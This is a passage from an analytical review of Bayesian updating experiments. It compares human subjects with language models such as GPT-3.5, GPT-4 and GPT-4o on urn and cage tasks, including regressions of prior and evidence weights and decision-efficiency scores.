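A regression on pooled choices describes an average subject, who may not resemble any actual student. If half the students follow Bayes' rule and half ignore the prior, the pooled coefficients will look as if everyone underweights the prior somewhat. El-Gamal and Grether therefore tried to identify the rule each student used.

There are 21 possible situations (three priors and seven samples), so there are more than two million ways to assign a cage to each. El-Gamal and Grether considered only the 512 cutoff rules, in which a student chooses cage A when the number of Ns exceeds some cutoff for that prior. They also assumed that every student sometimes picks a cage at random, equally often for all students and situations. They then searched for the set of rules that makes the observed choices most probable, assigning each student to the best-fitting rule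 and penalising every additional rule.

Three rules kept appearing, each with its own cutoffs for priors of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Bayes' rule has cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2. A student who ignores the prior has a cutoff of 3 throughout, which El-Gamal and Grether call the representativeness rule. The rule they call conservative gives the prior too much weight and has cutoffs of 5, 3 and 1. The older papers used "conservative" in a different sense.

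Each rule corresponds to a range of values for d/c. A sample with k Ns has a likelihood ratio of 2^(k − 3.51), so it is worth k − 3.51 doublings of the odds of cage A. The prior is worth −1, 0 or +1 doublings. A subject with weights c and d who makes no mistakes therefore chooses cage A when

- k > 3.51 + d/c, if the prior is 1/3
- k > 3.51, if the prior is 1/2
- k > 3.51 − d/c, if the prior is 2/3

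Since k is a whole number, many values of d/c lead to the same choices.

| Rule | Cutoffs | Values of d/c that produce it | Students, with three rules allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 4, 3, 2 | 0.51 to 1.49 | 120 |
| Representativeness | 3, 3, 3 | below 0.49 | 93 |
| Conservatism | 5, 3, 1 | 1.51 to 2.49 | 44 |

When El-Gamal and Grether assumed that all 257 students used the same rule, Bayes' rule fit the choices best. Once they allowed more rules, with a penalty for each one added, two rules gave the best result for the full sample. They classified 162 students as following Bayes' rule and 95 as ignoring the prior, though about 15% of choices still departed from the student's assigned rule. They concluded that experimental subjects aren't Bayesian, but that Bayes' rule is the rule people are most likely to use.

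The mix varied between groups. At Pasadena City College, more students ignored the prior than followed Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule fitted 68% of students who could earn the bonus and 58% of those on a flat fee, and the estimated rates of random choices were 26% and 35%, respectively. The labels for individual students are less reliable than the totals. When El-Gamal and Grether simulated students who followed Bayes' rule with a similar error rate and number of rounds, the procedure misclassified about 15% of them.

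In a 1999 follow-up, El-Gamal and Grether tested whether subjects respond to what the cages contain. According to Mu and colleagues, 79 students at the University of Wisconsin faced the California design and a new design on successive days. In the new design, the sample had seven draws and the designated balls made up 40% of cage A and 60% of cage B, so a high count now favoured cage B. The students' choices reversed, which a crude habit such as "many designated balls means cage A" can't explain. Most of their disagreements came where the correct probability was close to 50%.

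### Beliefs that choices cannot reveal

A student who fits Bayes' rule in this experiment may still have beliefs that are far from Bayesian. Suppose that c and d are equal, and call their common value λ. Then

subjective odds = (correct odds)^λ

If the correct odds are above 1, the subjective odds are above 1 too, for any positive λ. When the reward is the same for either cage, the best choice is the cage with a probability above 50%. A subject with c = d who makes no mistakes therefore makes the same choices as a perfect Bayesian. For example, with six Ns and a prior of 2/3, the correct probability of cage A is 92%. Someone with c and d at 0.3 believes it is 67%, and someone with both at 3 believes it is 99.9%, so both choose A, as a perfect Bayesian would.

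Choices between these cages don't even determine d/c exactly, because any value between 0.51 and 1.49 produces the same choices. In Benjamin's pooled estimates for paid participants, d/c is 1.13. A subject with the estimated weights would underuse both the evidence and the prior by more than half and still match Bayes' rule in all 21 situations. More draws, more priors or more varied cages would narrow the range, but they could never distinguish one value of λ from another.

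Unequal payoffs can reveal differences in confidence. Suppose that correctly naming cage A pays $1, correctly naming cage B pays $4, and a wrong answer pays nothing. A subject should then choose A only if its probability is at least 80%. In the example with six Ns, the Bayesian is 92% sure of A and chooses it, for an expected $0.92. The subject with λ at 0.3 is only 67% sure and chooses B, which has an expected payoff of $0.33 under the correct probability. Mu and colleagues prove that a subject chooses optimally under every possible payoff only if their beliefs are exactly Bayesian and they make no random errors.

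Random errors carry some information about beliefs. If a subject makes more errors when the two cages seem almost equally likely, the error rate is some evidence of how sure the subject is. Mu and colleagues show that researchers can in principle recover c and d from these errors, given enough data and a particular assumption about how the errors arise. But they concede that distinguishing a Bayesian who makes many errors from a careful subject whose beliefs barely change is hard in practice.

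### Paying for a probability

The more direct approach is to ask for the probability. In 2009, the economists Charles Holt and Angela Smith did this with two cups, one with two thirds light balls and the other with one third. The priors were again 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the samples had between zero and four balls. To reward honest answers, they used a lottery that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had introduced in 1964, known as the BDM mechanism. It works as follows:

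1. The subject reports a probability r that the sample came from cup A.
2. The experimenter draws a random number p between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
3. If p is below r, the subject wins a prize if the cup really was A.
4. Otherwise, the subject wins the same prize with probability p.

The subject bets on cup A unless the lottery offers a chance at least as good as the reported one. Suppose someone believes the probability is 60% but reports 80%. If p is 0.7, they keep a bet they think has a 60% chance, when an honest report would have given them the lottery's 70% chance. If they report 40% and p is 0.5, they get the lottery's 50% chance instead of 60%. Reporting 60% avoids both losses. Since there is only one prize to win, it doesn't matter whether the subject likes or dislikes risk.

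For someone whose true belief is q, the expected winnings as a share of the prize are

(1 − r²)/2 + r × q

This is highest when r equals q. The loss from any other report is (r − q)²/2, so misstating a belief by 20 percentage points costs only 2% of the prize, and misstating it by 10 points costs 0.5%, which gives people little financial reason to report carefully.

The procedure is also hard to follow, and Holt later acknowledged that subjects may struggle to understand it. Few people will work out for themselves that truthful reports maximise their winnings. Holt and Smith's instructions told subjects this outright, which helps if they believe it. Mu and colleagues suspect that the extra step may still add noise.

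When subjects report probabilities, a regression of log-odds estimates c and d separately, not just their ratio. Mu and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the 22 subjects in Holt and Smith's laboratory experiment and found two types. About 45% were "noisy Bayesians", whose answers scattered widely but showed no systematic bias. The rest gave more weight to the prior than to the sample, and their answers rose less steeply than the correct probabilities. Benjamin counts Holt and Smith's study among those that found too little weight on priors. The two descriptions are compatible if these subjects underused both the prior and the sample, and underused the sample more. When Mu and colleagues applied the same procedure to Holt and Smith's online experiment, they found no noisy Bayesians. In that experiment, 62% of subjects gave more weight to the prior and 38% gave more to the sample.

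### Decision efficiency

Mu and colleagues also ask how much these errors reduce expected winnings. Their measure, decision efficiency, is a subject's expected winnings divided by those of a perfect Bayesian in the same situations, and they later use it to compare people with ChatGPT. Unlike accuracy, the share of choices that agree with Bayes' rule, it reflects how serious each mistake is. When the probability of cage A is 58%, choosing B lowers the chance of winning from 58% to 42%. When the probability is 92%, choosing B lowers it from 92% to 8%. The second mistake lowers efficiency about five times as much as the first, although both count equally toward accuracy.

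An efficiency score needs a reference point, since even poor strategies earn something. The following figures apply to Grether's cages if the three priors are equally common and the subject follows the rule without slips:

| Rule | Chance of naming the right cage | Decision efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 69.8% | 100% |
| Conservatism (5, 3, 1) | 68.2% | 98% |
| Ignore the prior (3, 3, 3) | 66.8% | 96% |
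| Ignore the sample and follow the prior | 61.1% | 88% |
| Toss a coin | 50.0% | 72% |

A subject who ignores the prior entirely (d = 0) loses only 4% of the available winnings. The prior changes the right choice only when the two cages are almost equally probable, so choosing wrongly in those cases costs little.

The human scores look less impressive against this scale. Mu and colleagues' headline figure is an average efficiency of 96%, even though only about half of the subjects count as noisy Bayesians. By experiment, the averages are about 93% for the California students, 96% for Holt and Smith's laboratory subjects and 91% for their online subjects. A perfectly consistent student who ignored the prior would score higher than the California average.

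Mu and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to noise. In their model, a subject first forms a belief with weights c and d, then chooses a cage, making errors less often the further the belief is from 50%. They used the model to sort 221 of the California students into three types.

| | Overweight the sample | Less noisy Bayesians | Very noisy Bayesians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of students | 51% | 29% | 20% |
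| Evidence weight c | 3.43 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Prior weight d | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| Noise in choices | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Decision efficiency | 95% | 98% | 82% |

At a noise level of 0.75, someone who is 92% sure of cage A still picks B a quarter of the time. At 0.16, they pick B less than 1% of the time. The students who overweighted the sample had biased beliefs but earned considerably more than the very noisy Bayesians, because they made fewer costly mistakes in easy cases.

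"Bayesian" in this table means only that a statistical test could not reject equal weights on the sample and the prior, and the estimates behind that test are imprecise. For the less noisy group, the standard errors are 0.81 for c and 1.01 for d, so the data are compatible with anything from severe neglect of one source to heavy overuse of it. A test of whether both weights are exactly 1 only narrowly fails to reject that hypothesis (p = 0.07). The high c in the largest group also depends on the assumed form of the errors, since choices alone can't establish how extreme a belief is. Its direction is at least plausible, because the two cages are fairly similar and people tend to overinfer in such cases.

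Payment made little difference on this measure. Average efficiency was 93.5% for students who could earn the bonus and 92.3% for those on a flat fee, and the gap was not statistically significant. El-Gamal and Grether had found that paid students followed Bayes' rule more closely and made fewer random choices. Both results can be true if payment mostly improved choices in which little was at stake. However, the reanalysis lacked the records of 26 paid students, which had become unreadable.

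The paper's account of these human data changed during 2025. The April version stayed close to El-Gamal and Grether's conclusion that Bayes' rule was the single best model for predicting people's choices, although a significant share of subjects were biased. The December version strongly rejects the hypothesis that Bayes' rule governs people's choices and emphasizes how well people do without it. These statements don't conflict, since the best single rule for a mixed group can still describe half of its members badly. But a reader of the April version could conclude that people are roughly Bayesian, whereas the December version claims only that they choose well when the reward is the same for either cage.

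Holt and Smith's subjects never chose a cup, so Mu and colleagues assumed that each would have picked the cup they gave a probability above 50%. On that assumption, the subjects who leaned towards the prior were slightly more efficient than the noisy Bayesians, at 97% against 95%. The score doesn't depend on how far above 50% an answer is, so even a person who answers 70% in Edwards's poker-chip problem would have a decision efficiency of 100%.

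## The wheel and the urns: estimating a language model's weights

Collecting many probability estimates from a language model costs almost nothing, so a researcher can run a regression on the log-odds of the answers and estimate c and d separately for dozens of models. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to do so on a broad scale. It consists of seven experiments from cognitive psychology, including an urn problem, rewritten as text prompts. The models it tested are now several generations old and the results are mostly of historical interest, but later studies still use the same kind of regression.

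### One spin and one ball

A wheel of fortune has ten equal sections, each labelled F or J. Someone spins it and draws one ball from the urn with the matching letter. The prompt states how many sections have each letter, what each urn contains and the colour of the ball drawn. The model then estimates the probability that the ball came from urn F.

In the printed example, six of the wheel's ten sections are labeled F. Urn F holds eight red balls and two blue, urn J holds two red and eight blue, and the ball drawn is red. The wheel gives prior odds of 6/4, or 1.5, in favor of urn F, and the red ball has a likelihood ratio of 4. The posterior odds are therefore 6, so the correct answer is 86%.

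The task comes from *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), in which Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues gave it to people. CogBench uses their values for the wheel and the urns. In one condition, the urns are informative and the wheel is not. The majority colour makes up 70%, 80% or 90% of an urn, and the prior is 50% or 60%. The other condition swaps these values, so a strong wheel never comes with a strong urn.

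Each prompt ends partway through the answer, just after "0.", and the model fills in the next token, so it has no room to reason. Coda-Forno and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable token, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. They ran 100 simulations per model, but mirrored urns with these values allow only a few dozen different problems, so many of the simulations must have been repeats. The 100 answers therefore carry less information than 100 answers from different people would.

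The 35 models include GPT-4, Claude-1, Claude-2 and Google's PaLM 2, but 24 of them are versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, so the set is less varied than one would expect from its size. Coda-Forno and colleagues give the total as 40 in the abstract of their published version.

### Fitting the regression by hand

The regression is the logarithmic form of the generalised Bayes' rule, with a constant added:

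log-odds of the answer = b₀ + d × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

The table shows how the method works on four invented answers. The ball is red each time, and urn J mirrors urn F.

| F sections on the wheel | Red balls in urn F | Log prior odds | Log likelihood ratio | Correct answer | Invented answer | Log-odds of invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 69% | 68% | 0.75 |
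| 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 86% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 86% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 94% | 93% | 2.59 |

We can find d by comparing rows with the same urns but different wheels. Going from six F sections to eight adds 0.98 to the log prior odds. The log odds of the answer rise by 1.44 with the weaker urns (from 0.75 to 2.20, with the rise calculated before rounding) and by 1.43 with the stronger ones. Dividing the average rise by 0.98 gives a d of 1.47.

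The evidence weight, c, comes from comparing rows with the same wheel and different urns. The log likelihood ratio goes up by 0.98 between these rows, but the answers move by only 0.40 and 0.39, so c is 0.40. In the first row, 1.47 × 0.41 plus 0.40 × 0.41 is about 0.76, which matches the answer, so the constant, b₀, is zero. A least-squares fit to these four rows gives the same three numbers. With messier data, it finds the weights that minimize the total squared error.

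This subject overuses the wheel and underuses the ball. We can calculate this only because the wheel and the urns varied independently. If the experimenter had used only the first and last rows, where the prior and the evidence are equally strong, the answers would depend only on the sum of the weights, 1.87. A subject with both weights at 0.93 would give the same two answers as this one. Repeating these problems or testing more subjects would not separate the two weights.

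The intercept, b₀, is the log-odds a subject would report when the wheel and the ball are both neutral. Under Bayes' rule, it is zero. A positive intercept is a bias toward urn F unrelated to the evidence, perhaps because the model tends to favour the letter F or to write numbers such as 0.7. Swapping the urns' labels would help separate these explanations.

Without an intercept in the regression, a constant lean in the answers can distort the weights on the wheel and the ball. If the invented subject had added 0.5 to the log-odds of every answer, which is like saying 62% when there is no evidence, leaving out the intercept would have raised both weights by 0.24, to 1.71 for d and 0.64 for c. Rounded or extreme answers can also distort the weights, since the step from 95% to 99% is very large in log-odds.

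### High scores with lopsided weights

CogBench also scores each model on "posterior accuracy", which is 1 minus the distance between its answer and the correct one. The invented subject's answers are off by about 1, 10, 4 and 1 percentage points, so its average accuracy is 96%, even though it gives the prior more than three times the weight of the evidence.

Part of the reason is that the two errors offset each other when the wheel and the ball favor the same urn. Too much weight on the wheel then makes up for too little on the ball, almost completely if the two pieces of evidence are equally strong. Errors in the weights also change the probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Finally, even crude strategies score fairly high on these four problems. A subject who ignored the ball and repeated the prior would score 86%, and one who always said 50% would score 66%.

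The real models showed the same combination. Coda-Forno and colleagues highlight seven well-known models and report that all seven excel at the task but put much more weight on the prior than on the observation. Mu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 instead ignored the prior in Grether's task.

Coda-Forno and colleagues take the heavy prior weights as a sign of "strong biases that are difficult to alter", but the experiment doesn't support that much. The prior in this task is a count of sections on a wheel, which the model reads in the same prompt as the contents of the urns. A model that relies heavily on the prior is therefore giving one number in the prompt more weight than another. The experiment doesn't test whether the model would resist changing an opinion formed in training.

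Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models estimated posteriors more accurately when they wrote out some reasoning first. They asked five models (GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude-1, Claude-2 and LLaMA-2) to break the problem into smaller steps, in at most 100 words, before answering. This raised posterior accuracy by 9.01% on average. Asking the models instead to step back and first name the relevant concepts and principles raised it by 3.10%. They report the gain only for accuracy, so it's unclear whether reasoning made the two weights more equal or brought the answers closer to the correct ones in some other way.

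### System neglect and the human yardstick

People who did this task gave the prior and the evidence similar weights, both below 1. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this system neglect, a term they take from the decision researchers Cade Massey and George Wu. Massey and Wu used it slightly differently in their 2005 work on how people detect sudden changes, to mean that people reacted mainly to the signal and too little to the system that produced it. As a result, people underreacted to precise signals and overreacted to noisy ones.

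Benjamin found low weights on both sources in the poker-chip experiments too, though *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* (Howe, Perfors and colleagues, 2022) notes that the pattern varies with the person and the situation.

The weights also depend on experience. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that people learn to infer from the problems they meet, and become good at the kinds they meet most. In their experiment, changing the mix of problems could make people underreact to the evidence or to the prior. Coda-Forno and colleagues wanted to measure how people weigh the two before practice, so they used only each person's first answer. Two weights can't be estimated from one answer, so the human benchmark is a pooled average across people.

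That benchmark strongly affects how CogBench's results look, because its main charts show "human-normalised" values instead of c and d themselves. On this scale, 0 is a subject who answers at random and 1 is the average person. A random subject's weights are zero on average, so the normalised value is the model's weight divided by the human one. A model that scores 1 on both measures would therefore share the human errors.

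Dividing a model's weights by the human averages can be misleading. If the human averages matched Benjamin's pooled estimates, 0.70 for c after a single draw and 0.60 for d, a perfect Bayesian with both weights at 1 would appear on the chart at 1.43 for the evidence and 1.67 for the prior. It would look like a subject who overuses both sources and leans toward the prior. Because people's two weights are similar, a prior bar much taller than the evidence bar still means that the model favours the prior. But a reader can't tell from the chart alone whether a tall bar means too much weight or about the right amount.

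### Estimates for newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models and more realistic tasks, but most lack a feature that made the urn problem easy to interpret.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to forecast growth. In the household version, the prompt gave the model the role of a 35-year-old who had expected household income to grow by 3%. It then presented two pieces of news, one about personal income and one about national GDP, each either plus or minus 5%, and asked for a new forecast. In the other version, the role was a chief executive forecasting profits. The study ran every combination of news 30 times for each model and role, for 720 trials in all.

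The regression works on growth rates, not log-odds, so the weights are not c and d. In this setting a forecaster who averages the sources correctly has weights that add up to 1. For the household role, Wang and Liu report:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the earlier expectation | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Weight on personal news | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Weight on national news | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
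| Sum | 1.67 | 2.18 | 1.34 |

All three models gave personal news at least as much weight as national news, and all three sums are well above 1. The first row is much harder to interpret because the earlier expectation was 3% in every trial and the regression has no intercept. The coefficient on that expectation therefore acts as the intercept and can't measure the expectation's effect. GPT-4o's four average forecasts were 7.02%, −4.95%, 2.38% and 1.25%. Their mean is 1.43%, and dividing it by 3% gives 0.48, the reported "prior weight". A model could produce the same number by discounting its earlier expectation, or by keeping it but reacting more strongly to bad news than to good. The forecasts do show the second pattern, since two pieces of good news raised GPT-4o's forecast by about 4 points and two pieces of bad news lowered it by about 8.

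The estimates for the chief executive are less reliable. Gemini's reported prior weight in that role is 0.86, but the paper's average forecasts imply 0.54.

Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, stayed closer to Grether's equation. They used 4,975 questions from four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge, and models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. A model first spread its probability over the possible answers, then saw some outside evidence, such as a critique or the scores of an automatic checker, and spread its probability again. Their regression gives the prior and the evidence a single shared exponent:

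log new probability = α × (log old probability + log evidence) + constant

This fits fairly well, explaining about 76% of the variation on average. The exponent changes with the prompt and with how the evidence is built, and tends to fall when the model revises its answer repeatedly.

But the equation assumes that c equals d, so it can't detect a preference for one source over the other. The invented subject above, with weights of 1.47 and 0.40, would get a single exponent between the two. The evidence here also has no objective strength. An urn's contents fix the likelihood ratio of a red ball, but Farmer and colleagues had to choose their own rule for turning critiques and checker scores into numbers, and a different rule would give a different α. They therefore treat α as a description of one set-up rather than a property of the model.

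### Too little prior in a social setting

Some newer results conflict with CogBench's finding. In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) studied social learning, in which people see what others chose before they decide for themselves. Their subjects were copies of EXAONE Deep 32B, a reasoning model from LG, each playing a customer deciding whether to buy a new car. Each customer sees the earlier customers' decisions and a private message about the car. The message has a known probability of being right. The customer then states how likely the car is to be good.

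To isolate the updating, Arghal and colleagues gave the model a prior and one new signal. It moved too little when the signal agreed with the prior and too much when the signal contradicted it. They don't estimate c or d, but a low prior weight on its own would produce both errors. Suppose the prior is 80% and a message is right 70% of the time:

| Message | Bayes' rule | Same evidence weight, prior weight of 0.5 |
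|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the prior | 90% | 82% |
| Contradicts the prior | 63% | 46% |

In the first row, the estimate of the subject with the low prior weight rises by 2 points instead of 10, and in the second it falls by 34 instead of 17. The subject seems to underreact in the first case and overreact in the second, although it treats both messages exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

In theories of social learning, a cascade begins when the public evidence is so strong that everyone ignores their private signal and copies the crowd. A third finding, from Arghal and colleagues, is that their model customers needed stronger public evidence than Bayesians before they joined a cascade. The second row is consistent with this, since a Bayesian at 63% still buys the car despite the bad message, while the subject at 46% doesn't.

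The model's stated probabilities in this study seem meaningful because its choices mostly matched them. When it had to decide whether to buy, it overwhelmingly bought if it had reported a probability above 50% and declined otherwise. When offered a prize worth 1 if the car was good, it mostly accepted prices below its stated probability and refused prices above it. Few urn experiments with models include such a check.

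*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports a similar result. The models it tested proposed batches of candidates to test, saw the results and proposed more. Background information improved their choices only a little, which could mean either that they relied on it and ignored the data, or that they overreacted to the data and stopped using the background information. A second language model read their reasoning and estimated their beliefs at each step. For every model, dataset and type of prompt, these beliefs changed more than the reduction in uncertainty justified, which rules out the explanation that the models ignored the data.

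CogBench's models answered with a single token, while the models in both of these studies reasoned first. That may be why these studies didn't find the heavy weight on priors that CogBench did, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. A fair test would give a current model the original wheel and urns, with and without reasoning before it answers, and fit both weights in each condition.

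Such a test would also have to keep the instructions fixed. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models acted as jurors who heard evidence over three rounds. When the prompt told large models to update by Grether's two-weight rule, or by one of several other rules from economics, they reproduced the pattern that the rule predicts. But models of every size departed from Bayes' rule even when the prompt told them to follow it.

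## ChatGPT as a subject in Grether's experiment

After reanalysing the human data, Mu and colleagues gave the same problems to three versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, released in 2022, GPT-4, in 2023, and GPT-4o, in 2024). They fitted the same model of beliefs and choices to the answers to compare the decision efficiency of people and machines. The main figures they report are 75% for GPT-3.5, 93% for GPT-4, 99% for GPT-4o and 96% for people, all from Holt and Smith's task, in which the subject reports a probability. The differences were much smaller in Grether's task, in which the subject only names a cage.

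### Turning the instructions into prompts

Mu and colleagues copied the 1999 Wisconsin experiment for the cage task, in which 79 students faced both the six-draw and the seven-draw design. The detailed results for ChatGPT come from the six-draw design and, according to a footnote, seven draws gave similar results. For the task of reporting probabilities, they copied Holt and Smith's laboratory experiment with 22 subjects. Each simulated subject received the same priors and samples as one human participant, so each model had 79 simulated subjects in the cage task and 22 in the probability task.

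These subjects differed only in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Mu and colleagues drew a value between 0.01 and 1.2 for each subject to create some of the variety among people. They sent every round as a separate request, so a subject had no memory of earlier rounds. If a reply broke off before giving an answer, they sent the request again.

The cage prompt closely follows the human instructions and even includes a promise of money for correct decisions. In the printed example, a roll of 1 to 3 on a ten-sided die selects cage A, and the sample contains three Ns and three Gs. The prior odds of cage A are 3/7 and the likelihood ratio is 0.70, so the posterior probability of cage A is 23% and the right answer is cage B.

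The prompt for Holt and Smith's task is much longer. It explains the BDM lottery, with a prize of $1,000, and asks for the number that maximises the chance of winning. Holt and Smith had told their human subjects that honest reports would maximise their winnings, but the printed prompt omits this. A model therefore had to calculate the posterior and also infer that reporting it would give the best chance of winning.

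Mu and colleagues gave each prompt two alternative endings. One asked the model to describe its reasoning in separate steps before giving a final answer in a fixed format, and the other told it to give only the answer. They present the results with reasoning because people normally use ChatGPT that way. In a footnote, they say that suppressing the reasoning may worsen performance but does not change their main results. They say the same of a version that replaced the balls and urns with fish and ponds.

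### Results by model

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cages: decision efficiency | 84.9% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Cages: choices that agree with Bayes' rule | 59.4% | 77.7% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| Holt and Smith: decision efficiency | 75.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Holt and Smith: choices that agree with Bayes' rule | 58.1% | 84.0% | 98.2% | 87.4% |
| Holt and Smith: variation in reports explained by the correct answer | 0.7% | 41.8% | 88.0% | 63.5% |

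Mu and colleagues describe this as a rise from subhuman to superhuman performance in three years. The evidence for this is strong in Holt and Smith's task, where GPT-4o leads people by 3.4 points and the standard errors are well below one point. In the cages, GPT-4o leads by only one point in efficiency, or just under two standard errors, and the best of the three human types reached 99.5%. GPT-4 and the students are too close to tell which did better. The standard errors also cover only the variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt, so they don't measure how another wording would have changed the scores.

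GPT-3.5 did worse than its neglect of the prior can explain. The printed six-draw examples use priors of 30%, 40% and 70% for cage A. A subject who ignored the prior but always picked the cage more likely to produce the sample would have an efficiency of about 91%, 99% and 92% at those priors. GPT-3.5's overall efficiency was 85%. Unless the experiment often used more extreme priors, the model must also have misjudged the samples or chosen partly at random.

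GPT-3.5's reports in Holt and Smith's task were almost unrelated to the correct answers. Mu and colleagues sorted the GPT-3.5 subjects into two types. One type's median report was 100% when the correct answer was 10%, and the other's was 10% when the correct answer was close to 100%. On average, the reports didn't rise when the prior or the sample favoured cup A more strongly. Mu and colleagues attributed this to a failure to use Bayes' rule. But a subject who misunderstood the lottery could also report 100% for an unlikely cup, and Mu and colleagues examined the written reasoning only for the cages. The 75% may therefore reflect GPT-3.5's handling of a confusing payment rule as much as its updating.

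The newer models improved mainly by becoming less erratic. Mu and colleagues estimate the typical size of the random error in a report, measured in log-odds, at 2.8 and 2.1 for the two types of GPT-3.5 subject and at 0.4 and 0.0025 for the two types of GPT-4o subject. An error of 2.8 turns an answer of 80% into either 20% or 98%. An error of 0.4 turns it into 73% or 86%, which is about as noisy as the steadier group of Holt and Smith's human subjects, and an error of 0.0025 is too small to notice. One type of GPT-4 subject still leaned towards cup A when the correct answer was around 20% or 80%, but GPT-4o no longer did.

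Some of the noise came from the temperatures the experimenters chose. In the cages, the less erratic GPT-3.5 subjects had an average temperature of 0.43, roughly half that of the others. Mu and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that their method correctly detects differences between subjects. It also means that the efficiency scores depend on the chosen range of temperatures.

The last row of the table measures how closely the reports follow a straight line when plotted against the correct answers. Any rising line counts, so a high score doesn't mean the reports are correct. Someone who always moved half as far from 50% as they should would score 100%.

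### Errors in the written reasoning

An experimenter rarely sees how a person reached an answer, but the models had written out their steps. Mu and colleagues took 500 random answers per model from the six-draw cages and had another OpenAI model, o3-mini, mark them like exam scripts. The grader received the original problem, a worked solution and a rubric with nine possible errors. These are the most informative results:

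| Share of answers with the error | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the contents of the cages | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Ignored the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Ignored the sample | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Miscalculated the likelihoods | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Wrong or missing posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Final choice contradicted the reasoning | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
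| Choice disagreed with Bayes' rule | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

GPT-3.5 usually calculated the sample's probability under each cage and compared the two numbers without using the prior. GPT-4 almost always used the prior but made arithmetic errors, mostly when raising fractions to powers. GPT-4o used the same method as GPT-4 with far fewer errors.

The table also shows that GPT-4's choices between the two cages make it look much better at calculating the posterior than it was. It calculated the posterior correctly in only 28% of its answers, yet 86% of its choices were right, because a wrong number often falls on the right side of 50%. The 86% is a direct count, while the 78% agreement in the earlier table probably comes from the fitted model of choices.

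GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 on nearly every measure but was no better at matching its final choice to its own calculation. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to leave results as exact but unwieldy fractions. In one answer it gave the probability of cage A as 2612736/4200459, which is 62%, and then chose cage B. A human grader who checked 50 of its answers found 17 that ended in fractions like this, and seven of those led to the wrong choice.

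Mu and colleagues compared the automatic grader, o3-mini, with a human grader on 50 answers from each model. The two agreed completely on whether an answer had ignored the prior or the sample. They agreed less about arithmetic. The human found calculation errors in 82% of GPT-4's answers, while o3-mini found them in 64%. The rubric may partly explain the gap, since it counts two values as equal if they match to two decimal places. The probability of one particular sequence of six balls is often around 0.01 or 0.02, so a badly wrong value can pass. GPT-4's arithmetic was probably worse than the table suggests, which doesn't affect the conclusion that arithmetic was its main problem.

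### How far the writing explains the answer

The grader's label "ignored the prior" describes what GPT-3.5 wrote, which may not be the cause of its mistake. In one printed example, the problem is the one above, with three Ns, three Gs and a prior of 30% for cage A. The answer never mentions the die. It gives the probability of the sequence as 8/729 (about 0.011) for cage A and 1/64 (about 0.016) for cage B, wrongly treats the first number as larger, and chooses A. With a correct comparison, the model would have chosen B, the right answer, without using the prior.

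In another example the sample is six Ns. ChatGPT's answer puts the probability of the sample at 0.012 for cage A (the true value is 0.088) and 0.015 for cage B, and concludes that B is slightly more likely. It then notes that cage A contains more N balls and chooses A. The calculation made B more likely, so it can't have produced the choice of A. The remark about resemblance might have, or the model might have been likely to choose A from the start and then generated text that led to that choice.

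Written steps can influence an answer without being the only influence. Mu and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) for the point that such reasoning is not always faithful. The contradiction rate in the table, under 5%, doesn't settle whether the reasoning is faithful, because a model that chose a cage first and then wrote a justification would also be consistent.

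The choices themselves are better evidence than the text. Mu and colleagues used only the choices to estimate the weights on the prior and the sample, and found that both types of GPT-3.5 subject gave the prior too little weight. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two weights were close to equal. The text and the choices therefore agree on which inputs affected the answers on average, but neither shows why the model gave a particular answer. To test that, an experimenter could change a number in the model's working, let the model continue from there, and see whether its choice changes.

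The grader's categories are also unclear at one point. Mu and colleagues treat a final choice that contradicts the reasoning as decision noise, like a person who knows the answer but ticks the wrong box. In the example they print, the answer correctly reaches 112/729 (0.154) for cage A and 1.5/16 (0.094) for cage B, but states that the second is greater and chooses B. The choice follows from that false comparison, so the mistake is another arithmetic error.

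### The disagreement with CogBench over priors

Mu and colleagues found that an older model, GPT-3.5, ignored the prior, while Coda-Forno and colleagues found that older models gave it far too much weight. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because GPT-4 is the only model in both studies. The closest model to GPT-3.5 in CogBench is text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model that may behave differently. The difference that needs explaining is in GPT-4, which relied heavily on the wheel in CogBench but weighted the prior and the evidence about equally in the cage experiment.

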